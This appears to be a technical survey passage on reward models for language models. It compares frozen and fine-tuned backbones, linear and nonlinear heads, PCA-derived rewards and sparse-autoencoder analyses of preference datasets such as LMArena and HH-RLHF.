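If the features are trained along with w, each gradient step changes w in proportion to a₁ and a₁ in proportion to w. Because w starts larger in size, a₁ moves faster and reaches zero while w is still about −1.7. (For small steps, a₁² − w² keeps its initial value of −3, so w can't get closer to zero than that.) From then on both numbers are negative, so their product is positive and the model ranks prose correctly. But a₂ is still 1, since no pair contained code, so w·a₂ is negative and the model prefers broken code.

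If w starts at −0.5, it changes sign instead of a₁, and the model ranks code correctly. Real heads usually start with small weights, so a complete reversal is an extreme case. Developers can reduce the risk further by fitting the head on frozen features before unfreezing the backbone, as Kumar and others recommended.

The regularised model offers some support for this explanation. At 400,000 pairs, the text loss added only 1.1 points on Unified-Feedback but 6.4 on HHH-Alignment, as we would expect if it protected features that the training data don't use. However, it can also prevent ordinary overfitting, which Yang and colleagues list as a separate benefit. The regularised model also had a nonlinear head, unlike the plain trained one. A more direct test would measure how far training moves the features of unfamiliar prompts, then check whether the model's mistakes are concentrated on prompts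 whose features moved most, or on those whose features failed to move along with the head.

### Larger backbones and image models

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained frozen and unfrozen reward models on 400,000 pairs from the same Unified-Feedback collection, using Llama backbones with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the frozen versions, they trained only nonlinear components on top of the base model's features.

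In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied reward models for responses about images. Their backbone was Qwen3-VL, which processes text and images. They averaged its hidden states over the words of the response and applied a linear head with 2,048 weights. In one comparison, they trained this head and, separately, the whole language backbone on the same 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of AI-generated preferences.

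| Backbone | Head on frozen features | Training pairs | Test set | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Nonlinear | 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Nonlinear | 400,000 | RewardBench | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Nonlinear | 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 67.5 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Nonlinear | 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 66.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Nonlinear | 400,000 | RewardBench | 74.9 | 74.1 |
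| Llama 3.1, 8B | Nonlinear | 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | Linear | 15,000 | RLAIF-V, held out | 55.1 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | Linear | 15,000 | Multimodal RewardBench | 57.7 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | Linear | 15,000 | VL-RewardBench, without pairs seen in training | 67.2 | 72.7 |

Freezing lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on all three tests. When frozen, the 8-billion-parameter version lost 2.7 points on familiar data and did slightly better on the other two, though its lead on HHH-Alignment is again only three or four pairs. Its average on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning pairs, includes a 3.9-point gain on safety and a 3.2-point loss on reasoning.

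With 400,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, freezing the features lowered scores on familiar data by 8.3 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, 5.3 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 2.7 for the larger Llama. Larger language models may represent more of what raters care about before any preference training. But these are only three models, from two families and two research groups with different training methods, so the trend still needs to be tested within one family.

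Wang and colleagues also tried the text loss from Yang and colleagues. It improved the 8-billion-parameter model on all three tests but made the 3-billion-parameter model worse on all three. This is hard to explain if the loss works by preventing distortion, unless its strength needs retuning for each backbone.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues froze only the embeddings, the first layer, which turns tokens into vectors. They used ordinary reward models of a different class, the one GRAM belongs to. These models take in both responses at once and predict the label "A" or "B", so they have no separate feature vector for each response. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.6% with the larger Llama and fell from 78.8% to 76.8% with the smaller one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the choice of frozen parameters matters. Every later layer could still change, so this experiment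 provides no evidence about fixed features.

### The choice of layer and pairs

The accuracy lost by freezing also depends on which layer of the backbone the features come from. Li and colleagues got the best results 4 layers below the top in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, 6 below in the 4-billion one and 12 below in the two largest. In the 4-billion-parameter model, moving the head from the last layer to the better one raised accuracy on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench from 57.5% to 63.3%. They used this benchmark to choose the layer, so the figure is somewhat optimistic. On VL-RewardBench, which they hadn't used to choose it, the gain was 2.1 points. Ordinary reward models take their features from the last layer. If text models behave the same way, some of the apparent loss from freezing in earlier studies came from using the wrong layer.

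The choice of training pairs made a similar difference. For their main method, Li and colleagues altered human-written captions, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one. The original caption always counted as preferred, so no one had to label the pairs. A frozen linear head trained on 15,000 such pairs scored 68.2% on Multimodal RewardBench. When trained on RLAIF-V, the same head scored 57.7% and the fully trained backbone scored 68.6%. On the main categories alone, the trained backbone led by about three points. The altered captions were more than twice as long as the RLAIF-V responses, so the comparison matches the number of pairs but not the amount of text.

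The same 2,048 features supported a much better linear reward when each pair isolated one fact, so a lack of information in the features does not fully explain the 11-point drop from freezing them with RLAIF-V. The responses in an RLAIF-V pair can differ in many ways, and a linear head has to learn from noisy labels which differences matter.

With a frozen backbone, the training settings had little effect on accuracy. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, penalty on large weights and reward scaling, and choosing the best one changed accuracy on the outside benchmark by only 0.03 percentage points. A convex loss makes such stability plausible, although their optimiser, AdamW, doesn't necessarily reach the minimum of a fixed convex objective.

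### Small models on stored embeddings

When the backbone is frozen, developers can compute each feature vector once and train any number of small models on the stored vectors. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reusing Embeddings* that research on reward models should work this way. They trained and tested 12,000 small reward models in less than a day without a GPU.

Sun and colleagues took their prompts from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Three language models each generated ten responses to every prompt, and a frozen Gemma 2B turned each response into 2,048 numbers. Sun and colleagues trained two kinds of nonlinear model on these numbers: a small neural network with fewer than 600,000 parameters, and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They compared these with a fine-tuned GPT-2 and a Gemma 2B fine-tuned with LoRA. With 10,000 pairs,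 the small network trained in 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the fine-tuned Gemma took 79 minutes on a GPU.

The preference labels came from a "golden" reward model, an existing reward model used in place of human judges. Sun and colleagues added errors to between 5% and 45% of the labels, more often when a pair's two rewards were close. The number of pairs ranged from 500 to 10,000.

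The small models matched the fine-tuned ones on harmlessness but did worse on helpfulness than the fine-tuned Gemma, which benefited more from additional and cleaner labels. When labels were scarce or very noisy, the small models did as well or better. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that the advantage of training the backbone grows with the amount of data.

The golden labels could bias the comparison in either direction. They avoid several difficulties of human data: the golden model's values are consistent, its preferences contain no cycles, and the added errors depend on the reward gap much as Bradley–Terry assumes. If its scores also depend mainly on things that any language model represents, such as whether a response refuses a dangerous request, frozen features will look better than they would with human raters. But golden reward models are usually fine-tuned language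 models, so a fine-tuned competitor can learn features that the golden model acquired in training and that a frozen Gemma may lack. Human labels wouldn't give the competitor that advantage. Determining which effect is larger would require repeating the experiment with human judgments.

### Updating only the head during reinforcement learning

A developer can also train the backbone first and freeze it later. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tests this during reinforcement learning, starting from a reward model whose features had already been trained on preference data. After each round, one variant retrained only the head, using the policy's highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as preference pairs. The reward model's own scores determined the labels, so the retraining used no new human judgments.

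The updates raised the length-corrected win rate against a reference chatbot from 29.5% to 32.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The gain for a smaller Qwen policy was 0.8 points. In a summarisation task, however, the win rate fell from 75.2% to 67.0%.

Retraining the whole reward model in advance on labelled pairs gave 31.5% for the Llama policy and 66.3% for summarisation, almost the same as the head updates. The paper's preferred method did much better, with 35.6% and 81.0%. It also keeps the reward model's backbone frozen, but adds a module that draws on the policy's current hidden states. In this setting, adding that information helped more than unfreezing the backbone. Because the hidden states change as the policy trains, the head no longer works with a fixed feature vector.

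### Linear and nonlinear heads

How much a linear head loses on frozen features is much less clear, because none of these experiments trained both kinds of head on the same frozen vectors. The available comparisons between heads disagree. *BaseReward (2025)*, which develops a reward model for images and text, found that a linear head performed worst of the designs tested and a two-layer head with a smooth nonlinearity performed best. The account of that comparison doesn't mention a frozen backbone.

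Yang and colleagues compared heads on trained backbones, using their regularised method:

| Backbone | Training pairs | Linear head, RewardBench | Nonlinear head, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 40,000 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Gemma, 2B | 400,000 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| Mistral, 7B | 40,000 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Mistral, 7B | 400,000 | 79.5 | 77.6 |

The linear head was about as good or better in all four cases. This doesn't show that preferences are linear in the original features, because training had changed those features. The strength of the text loss also differed, because Yang and colleagues found that a tenth of the usual value worked better with the linear head.

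A nonlinear head on frozen features doesn't guarantee a good fit either. *OR Else (2026)*, a paper on reinforcement learning, uses a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a nonlinear head with about a million parameters. After three passes through 8,000 pairs, the head ranked only 60–61% of its training pairs correctly. Poor features probably don't explain this, because ordinary least squares on 2,048 features in general position would match about 72% of the labels on 8,000 pairs even if the labels were random. The head had evidently not finished fitting the data, perhaps because training was short or because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the head. A frozen model's low score can therefore reflect how developers trained the head as much as what the features contain.

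The missing experiment would take little compute with stored embeddings. A researcher could fit a linear head and a small neural network to the same embeddings, tune each separately, and repeat the comparison for several layers and amounts of data. If the network's advantage over the linear head stayed near zero as the data grew, the linear assumption would be adequate for ranking with those features. If the advantage kept growing, some of the useful information would have to be in nonlinear terms or interactions between features.

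### What pair accuracy leaves untested

All these comparisons rely mainly on accuracy, which Razin and colleagues define as the share of held-out pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, with ties counting half.

The maximum possible accuracy is rarely 100%, because raters disagree. If every pair had a true reward gap of 1, even the true reward function would score only 73%. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 30% of human preference data is noise. Their trained Gemma's 72.1% may therefore be close to the maximum, so comparing the models with chance makes more sense. The frozen model scores 13.8 points above chance, and the trained one scores 22.1 points above.

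Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward gaps. If we multiply w by 10, every ranking stays the same, but a predicted preference of 73% becomes a near certainty. In reinforcement learning, this has the same effect as making the penalty for leaving the original model a tenth as strong. To check calibration, a developer can collect the held-out pairs for which the model predicts about 73% and see whether raters chose the favoured response about 73% of the time. A frozen linear head could rank responses well but fail this test because its reward gaps were too large or too small.

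Li and colleagues found a related problem with the size of reward differences. When they put captions with one altered fact into a pool of candidates, their reward models ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. But the two rewards differed by only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of rewards within the pool. Other differences between captions changed the reward about as much as a factual error did, so the models could detect an error in a matched pair and still fail to pick the most truthful of 16 different captions.

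Best-of-N sampling, which picks the candidate answer with the highest reward, is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. In tests by Li and colleagues, a reward model's benchmark accuracy didn't predict how much it helped. On 500 hard questions about photographs, the head on the 2-billion-parameter backbone chose a correct answer from 16 candidates 77.6% of the time. The head on the 8-billion-parameter backbone did so 74.0% of the time, though it had scored higher on the benchmark. A method with no reward training, which picks the answer that a language model rates most probable, got 76.0%.

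They then trained a new head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own outputs, which automatic checks had sorted into correct and incorrect. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the head it replaced. Yet the captions it selected mentioned objects missing from the picture 5.1 percentage points less often than the policy's default captions. The training labels for captions came from the same measure, so the result doesn't establish that the captions were more accurate in other respects.

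Even two heads with the same accuracy can reward different things. Li and colleagues trained two on separate parts of their altered captions. The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 72.0% and 78.4% at judging hallucinations and 63.4% and 56.8% at judging reasoning. The mathematics of a frozen linear head allows for this. If we add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the logistic loss and set the gradient to zero, we get

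w = (1/λ) × the average of gz over the pairs,

where g is the probability that the fitted model gives to the rejected response. The weights are an average of the feature differences in which the hardest pairs count most, so a different set of pairs gives a different reward. A benchmark checks only the sign of w·z on its own pairs.

Stronger optimisation makes more of these differences visible. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a golden model, then used them to select the best of up to 405 responses. With the Mistral backbone, the unregularised model's scores kept rising while the golden scores of its choices levelled off or fell, ending at about 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the regularised model. In reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, the golden scores for the unregularised models began to fall early in training.

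Transfer to new domains can fail just as badly with frozen features. In the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench, the caption-trained head of Li and colleagues scored 99.8% on the 2-billion-parameter backbone and 18.7% on the 8-billion one. They attribute both scores to response length. The smaller model's rewards fell with length and the larger one's rose, although the training method was the same. In about two thirds of the caption pairs, the original and altered captions were equally long, so these pairs gave the heads almost no information about how to score length. The loss also compared each original with altered captions of other images, and those comparisons gave the heads an unintended weight on length. Li and colleagues advise anyone choosing a reward model to test how well it picks the best of their own policy's samples.

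## What directions in difference vectors show

A linear reward model turns thousands of difference vectors into one weight vector. Some researchers study the difference vectors directly, to find out what raters care about or to build several rewards from one dataset. These vectors reflect both how the compared responses differ and which response people chose, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Rewards from principal components

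Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, wanted to recover several kinds of preference, such as a taste for humour or for safety, from ordinary preference pairs. Their method, Decomposed Reward Models, uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

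One study ran a frozen backbone over about 550,000 preference pairs and computed the feature difference z for each. It then applied PCA to the differences and used each component as the weight vector of a linear reward. PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, so the study included its negative as well. A backbone with 2,048 features therefore gives 4,096 rewards, but the study mostly used the 100 from the first 50 components and their negatives.

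They tested the rewards on RewardBench and on RPR, a benchmark for judging responses on particular qualities. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by the best of the 100 rewards and by an ordinary head trained on the same data.

| Test | Gemma 2B: trained head | Gemma 2B: best component | Llama 3 8B: trained head | Llama 3 8B: best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3 | 73.5 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
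| RPR, overall | 71.4 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| RPR, user-friendliness | 50.6 | 79.8 | 71.9 | 89.9 |
| RPR, linguistic creativity | 81.7 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 98.1 |
| RPR, scientific rigour | 88.1 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| RPR, humour | 69.0 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 95.2 |

The first component was the best one in all four overall comparisons and did about as well as the trained head. In the individual categories, other components often did much better.

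However, Luo and colleagues picked the best component for each category using the same pairs on which they report its score, and some categories have only slightly more than 80 pairs. If 100 rewards all had a true accuracy of 69% and made independent errors, the highest score among them on 84 pairs would be about 82%. The 96.4% for humour is too high to be due to chance alone, though chance may have raised it. The improvement in linguistic creativity with Gemma, from 81.7% to 88.5%, is no larger than we would expect from the selection alone.

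Both backbones in the table were also reward models that Yang and colleagues had already trained on preferences. The loss in such training pushes the features of preferred responses along the head's weight vector and those of rejected responses against it, so the feature differences are likely to be large along that vector. The first component may therefore do well because the earlier training with labels increased these differences.

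### Why high variance doesn't mean preference

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for linking principal components to preferences. They first centre the differences by subtracting their mean, so that z averages zero. They then look for the w that maximises

J(w) = E[ log σ(w·z) ] − λ‖w‖²,

where E is the average over the pairs and λ > 0 penalises large weights. The gradient is

E[ (1 − σ(w·z)) z ] − 2λw.

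For small reward gaps, they replace 1 − σ(t) with ½ + ct, where c is a constant that they leave unspecified. The ½ multiplies the average of z, which is zero after centring, so the gradient becomes cΣw − 2λw. It is zero when

Σw = (2λ/c) w,

which would make w an eigenvector of Σ and therefore a principal component.

The argument fails because c is negative. The slope of σ at zero is ¼, so 1 − σ(t) ≈ ½ − t/4 and c = −¼. The eigenvalue would have to be −8λ. But vᵀΣv is an average of squares, so Σ has no negative eigenvalues and the only solution is w = 0.

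This also holds without the approximation. J is strictly concave, so it has at most one maximum, and its exact gradient at w = 0 is half the average of z. Centring the differences makes that average zero, so the maximum is at w = 0 and the fitted reward model learns no preferences.

Luo and colleagues also state a version of the problem in which w has length 1, which rules out w = 0. For small gaps, the average of log σ(w·z) is then about −log 2 − wᵀΣw/8. This is largest for the component with the least variance, but they need it to be largest for the component with the most. They describe the link between PCA and preference learning as approximate, but with the correct sign there is no reason to expect the first component to be the preferred direction.

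Centring removes the part of the data that a reward model learns from first. Let m be the average of the original differences, each pointing from the rejected response to the preferred one. Without centring, the same approximation gives

w ≈ 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹ m.

If m is zero, so is w. The labels affect this formula only through m, because swapping the label of a pair changes z to −z, and

(−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ.

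Σ is therefore the same whichever responses the raters chose. Its eigenvectors, the uncentred principal components, describe how the responses differ and contain no information about what people prefer. Centring replaces Σ with Σ − mmᵀ, so the labels affect the components only by removing variance in the direction of the average preference.

Suppose the preferred response in each of four pairs has one more correct fact than the other. It is 300 words longer in two of the pairs and 300 words shorter in the other two. With length in hundreds of words, the differences are (1, 3), (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, −3), so that

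Σ = ( 1 0 ; 0 9 ).

Without centring, the first component is length, which ranks only half the pairs correctly, and the second is the number of correct facts, which ranks them all correctly. Centring turns the differences into (0, 3) and (0, −3), which leaves no variance in the number of correct facts. With thousands of features and a cut-off at 50 components, PCA on the centred differences would discard the only feature that mattered to the raters.

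The order of the components also depends on the units. If we measure length in thousands of words, the variances become 1 and 0.09, and the correct-facts feature becomes the first uncentred component.

PCA can't establish that a component is aligned with the majority preference, although the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the first component this way. If every rater had made the opposite choice, m would become −m, but Σ and Σ − mmᵀ would stay the same, so the components would too.

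### Choosing components with a few labels

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues gives better evidence that the components are useful. For each category, they took a few labelled pairs, 5 from RPR or 15 from RewardBench, and computed the average logistic loss ℓᵢ of each reward on them. They then combined the 100 weight vectors, giving the i-th a weight proportional to e^(−ℓᵢ). They repeated this with 20 samples of pairs, and also with 100 random weight vectors in place of the components. Where they tried two kinds of random vector, the table shows the better of the two results.

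| Backbone | Test | Trained head, not adapted | Random vectors, adapted | Components, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B language model | RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |
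| Gemma 2 9B language model | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

The trained head had no access to the extra labels, so the random vectors are the fairer baseline. With the smaller Gemma on RPR, they account for 13.4 of the 18.6 points that adaptation gained over the trained head. The components still beat them in every row. The difference was largest for the Gemma 2 9B language model, which was not already a reward model. (Luo and colleagues say that this model's components beat the trained head by 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR. Those are the relative gains over random vectors, while the gains over the trained head are 9.4% and 6.7%.)

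The components can help here even though they contain no information about preferences, because the extra pairs supply it. For any w, the loss of −w exceeds the loss of w by the average of w·z over those pairs. This average equals w·m̄, where m̄ is the mean difference of those pairs, so m̄ determines whether w or −w gets the larger weight. When the reward gaps are small, the combined weight vector is roughly proportional to the part of m̄ that lies in the space spanned by the 50 components. The method therefore replaces the mean difference of 550,000 pairs with one estimated from 5 or 15 pairs.

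PCA is best understood here as a way to reduce the number of features. A mean difference estimated from five pairs is very noisy in 2,048 dimensions, and keeping only the directions in which responses differ most removes much of that noise. One could test this explanation by randomly swapping the labels of half the original pairs before applying PCA. If the explanation is right, the adapted rewards should do about as well as before.

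### Measurable and expressed preferences

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) analyses the differences between responses before using any labels. It calls a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses in a dataset's pairs. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, formality cancels out of the differences and the dataset can't measure a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response people chose.

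Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find measurable preferences. Its encoder turns each vector into a list of feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder reconstructs the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each feature. Unlike in PCA, the directions don't have to be perpendicular.

Movva and colleagues put the two responses in each pair in random order. They turned each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers with an OpenAI embedding model, subtracted one vector from the other, and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the differences. The autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are nonzero for a typical pair. A positive value means the first response has more of the feature, and a negative value means the second does.

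GPT-5 then used five pairs with large values for each feature to write a description of it, such as "uses emojis". To test the description, a smaller model marked which response in each of 300 other pairs fitted it better. Movva and colleagues kept the feature only if these marks correlated significantly with the feature's values.

On average across seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test, compared with 4.9 of the first 32 components when Movva and colleagues applied PCA to the same differences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found a similar gap on 27,734 pairs, with 18 interpretable features from a sparse autoencoder and 4 from PCA. Luo and colleagues call their components interpretable because some score well on particular benchmark categories, but say they did not examine each one by hand. One Gemma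 component scored highest on both humour and user-friendliness.

Researchers partly determine how many sparse features they find by choosing the size of the autoencoder. On one dataset, Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct, interpretable features with a 32-feature autoencoder and 72 with a 128-feature one. The larger autoencoders didn't predict people's choices any better.

Two of the seven datasets are votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, and pairs of Reddit comments labelled by upvotes. The other five are PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference data for the Tulu 3 model, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness.

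The way researchers generate responses affects what a dataset can measure. Researchers gave participants in PRISM and Community Alignment the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. For Community Alignment, researchers asked a single model for four responses with "diverse values". Those responses differ more in substance, for example in whether they discuss social justice or environmental issues. Developers can check whether responses lack such differences before paying for labels.

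### From features to choices

Movva and colleagues find expressed preferences by fitting a logistic regression of the choice on each feature, controlling for the difference in length. They then calculate how much a response's predicted chance of being chosen changes when it has more of the feature than the other response.

| Dataset | Feature | Share of pairs in which it varies | Change in chance of winning (points) |
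|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | 9% | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | 18% | +10 |

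Many measurable differences have no detectable effect on the choice. In an earlier version of the same paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) list 22 interpretable features for LMArena, of which only 7 significantly predict the votes. One feature, giving a brief answer with no explanation, varies in a quarter of the pairs but changes the chance of winning by about one percentage point. PCA would rank a direction like this highly if it had enough variance, whether or not it affected the choice.

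Judges can also have opposite preferences about the same feature difference. Wedgwood and colleagues asked three AI judges, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to choose between responses that people had already compared. One feature was a focus on concrete structures and measurable processes instead of flexibility and uncertainty. All three tended to favour it, while people tended to reject it. Because the features were the same for every judge, this disagreement could appear only in the regression on the labels.

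Movva and colleagues use the AUC to measure how well the features predict choices. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first response won than to a random pair in which the second won. Guessing gives 0.5. The sparse features averaged 0.672 over five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

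Logistic regression on the full embedding differences gives an intermediate figure, 0.703. Going from 1,536 numbers to 32 sparse features therefore costs 0.031, and the fixed linear model on the full differences falls a further 0.063 short of the fine-tuned one. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embedding differences | Fine-tuned reward model |
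|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |

A linear model on fixed feature differences did almost as well as a fine-tuned reward model on LMArena, but on HH-RLHF it recovered only about half of the fine-tuned model's advantage over guessing. The features are embeddings of the response without the prompt, so a linear model can't use the prompt to decide when a feature is desirable. Embedding the prompt and response together gave an average of 0.704, hardly different from embedding the response alone.

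Wedgwood and colleagues found a larger gap for AI judges. Features from PCA or a sparse autoencoder on the differences had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67, while features from a neural network trained to predict the judgments reached 0.81 to 0.84. They conclude that judgments depend on embedding differences in a strongly nonlinear way. But the network also received the prompt, and it learned its features from the judgments. The other methods learned theirs without the judgments, although one then used them to select the 32 most predictive of its 128 features. Either advantage could explain part of the gap. Fitting a linear model to the full differences, then giving the prompt to both linear and nonlinear models, would separate these effects.

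### Changing the labels on purpose

The LMArena feature for refusals is largest in pairs where one chatbot refuses a harmful request and the other complies. Users almost always voted for the chatbot that complied. To test whether these votes make reward models less safe, Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest values and trained a reward model on the edited data.

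Swapping some of the preference labels in its training data raised a reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the original model's margin of error. The original model scored far below chance on safety, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers, and swapping the labels undid much of that. With frozen features, the same edit would leave the uncentred principal components unchanged, because swapping a label only reverses the sign of the difference vector z, which doesn't change zzᵀ.

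The researchers changed the labels themselves, so this experiment shows that the votes on those pairs affect what a reward model learns. It doesn't show that users voted against responses because they were refusals. Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them, though a reward model can learn a feature either way.

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability are 34 points less likely to win, even though 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. For example, one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping for environmental reasons. The annotators probably disliked the irrelevant advice, but a reward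 model might learn to penalise sustainability even when the user asks about it.

Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. An AI judge labeled 60.4% of these explanations as mentioning at least one of the four features active for the pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This suggests that many of the features are related to people's reasons, although people often describe their own reasons inaccurately. The regressions control only for length, so a feature's estimated effect can include the effects of features that often occur with it.

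### Encoding responses or differences

Movva and colleagues subtract the embeddings first and encode the difference. A reward model has to score each response separately, so it must encode first and subtract the results. If the encoder is a linear function E, the order makes no difference:

E(φ(x, y⁺)) − E(φ(x, y⁻)) = E( φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) ).

Sparse encoders are nonlinear because they set small values to zero. Take an encoder that keeps only the entry furthest from zero, and three responses A = (5, 4), B = (5, 1) and C = (3, 5):

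| Pair | Actual difference | Subtract, then encode | Encode, then subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| A and C | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (5, −5) |

Encoding first hides the difference between A and B, because their largest feature is the same. It also exaggerates the difference between A and C, because each response loses a different feature. Subtracting first avoids both problems, so it is better for describing how responses differ.

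However, encoded differences can produce preference cycles, just as cubed differences can. Suppose there are three other responses, A, B and C, and each feature has a weight of 1. A differs from B by (3, −2, −2), which the encoder reduces to a score of 3, so A wins. B differs from C by (−2, 3, −2), so B wins, also with a score of 3. But A differs from C by (1, 1, −4), which gives a score of −4, so C beats A. A regression on encoded differences can therefore describe a dataset, but it doesn't in general supply a reward for reinforcement learning.

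### Reward models with sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, encode responses before taking differences. They trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of ordinary web text. To build their reward model, SARM, they discarded the layers above that layer and added a linear head on top of the encoder. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

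The reward is a weighted sum of the encoded features, so each preference pair again reduces to a difference, here between the encoded features of the two responses. But Zhang and colleagues froze only the encoder and trained the backbone layers below it along with the head, so the encoder's inputs, and therefore the features, changed during training.

GPT-4o described the features after training, using texts that activated them. It described one positively weighted feature as "ethical considerations", although an example text for it is an ordinary closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. A negatively weighted feature activates on harmful advice, such as instructions for deleting evidence of a hack.

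A linear head makes it easy to change what the model rewards. Adding δ to one weight changes the reward gap of a pair by δ times the difference in that feature, and has no effect if the feature is inactive in both responses. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weight of one safety feature, and the rewards of preferred responses to safety questions rose while all the other rewards, taken together, barely changed. Those other rewards covered rejected responses to safety questions along with everything unrelated to safety, so an unwanted rise in the rewards of unsafe answers could have gone unnoticed.

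The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and a larger open reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, at 71.8. Replacing the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the autoencoder's training on web text helped. The ablation doesn't include an ordinary linear head on the same shortened backbone, so it is unclear whether the sparse features improve accuracy or only preserve it.

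Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, use a sparse autoencoder only to choose directions. They ran preferred and rejected responses through an existing autoencoder and counted how often each feature was active in each group. They then selected the 128 features most typical of preferred responses and the 128 most typical of rejected ones. If a feature counts as 1 when active and 0 when not, the gap between its two frequencies is its average difference between preferred and rejected responses, so the selection relies on the same kind of mean difference that centring removes in Decomposed Reward Models.

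SparseRM then takes the dot product of the original hidden state with each selected feature's decoder direction. This step is linear, so the order of projecting and subtracting doesn't matter. But the final head is nonlinear, so the reward gap depends on more than the difference between the two hidden states.

Liu and colleagues compared several inputs to the head, using hidden states from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The figures are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly on two safety datasets and one about truthfulness:

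| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded sparse features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Projections onto selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

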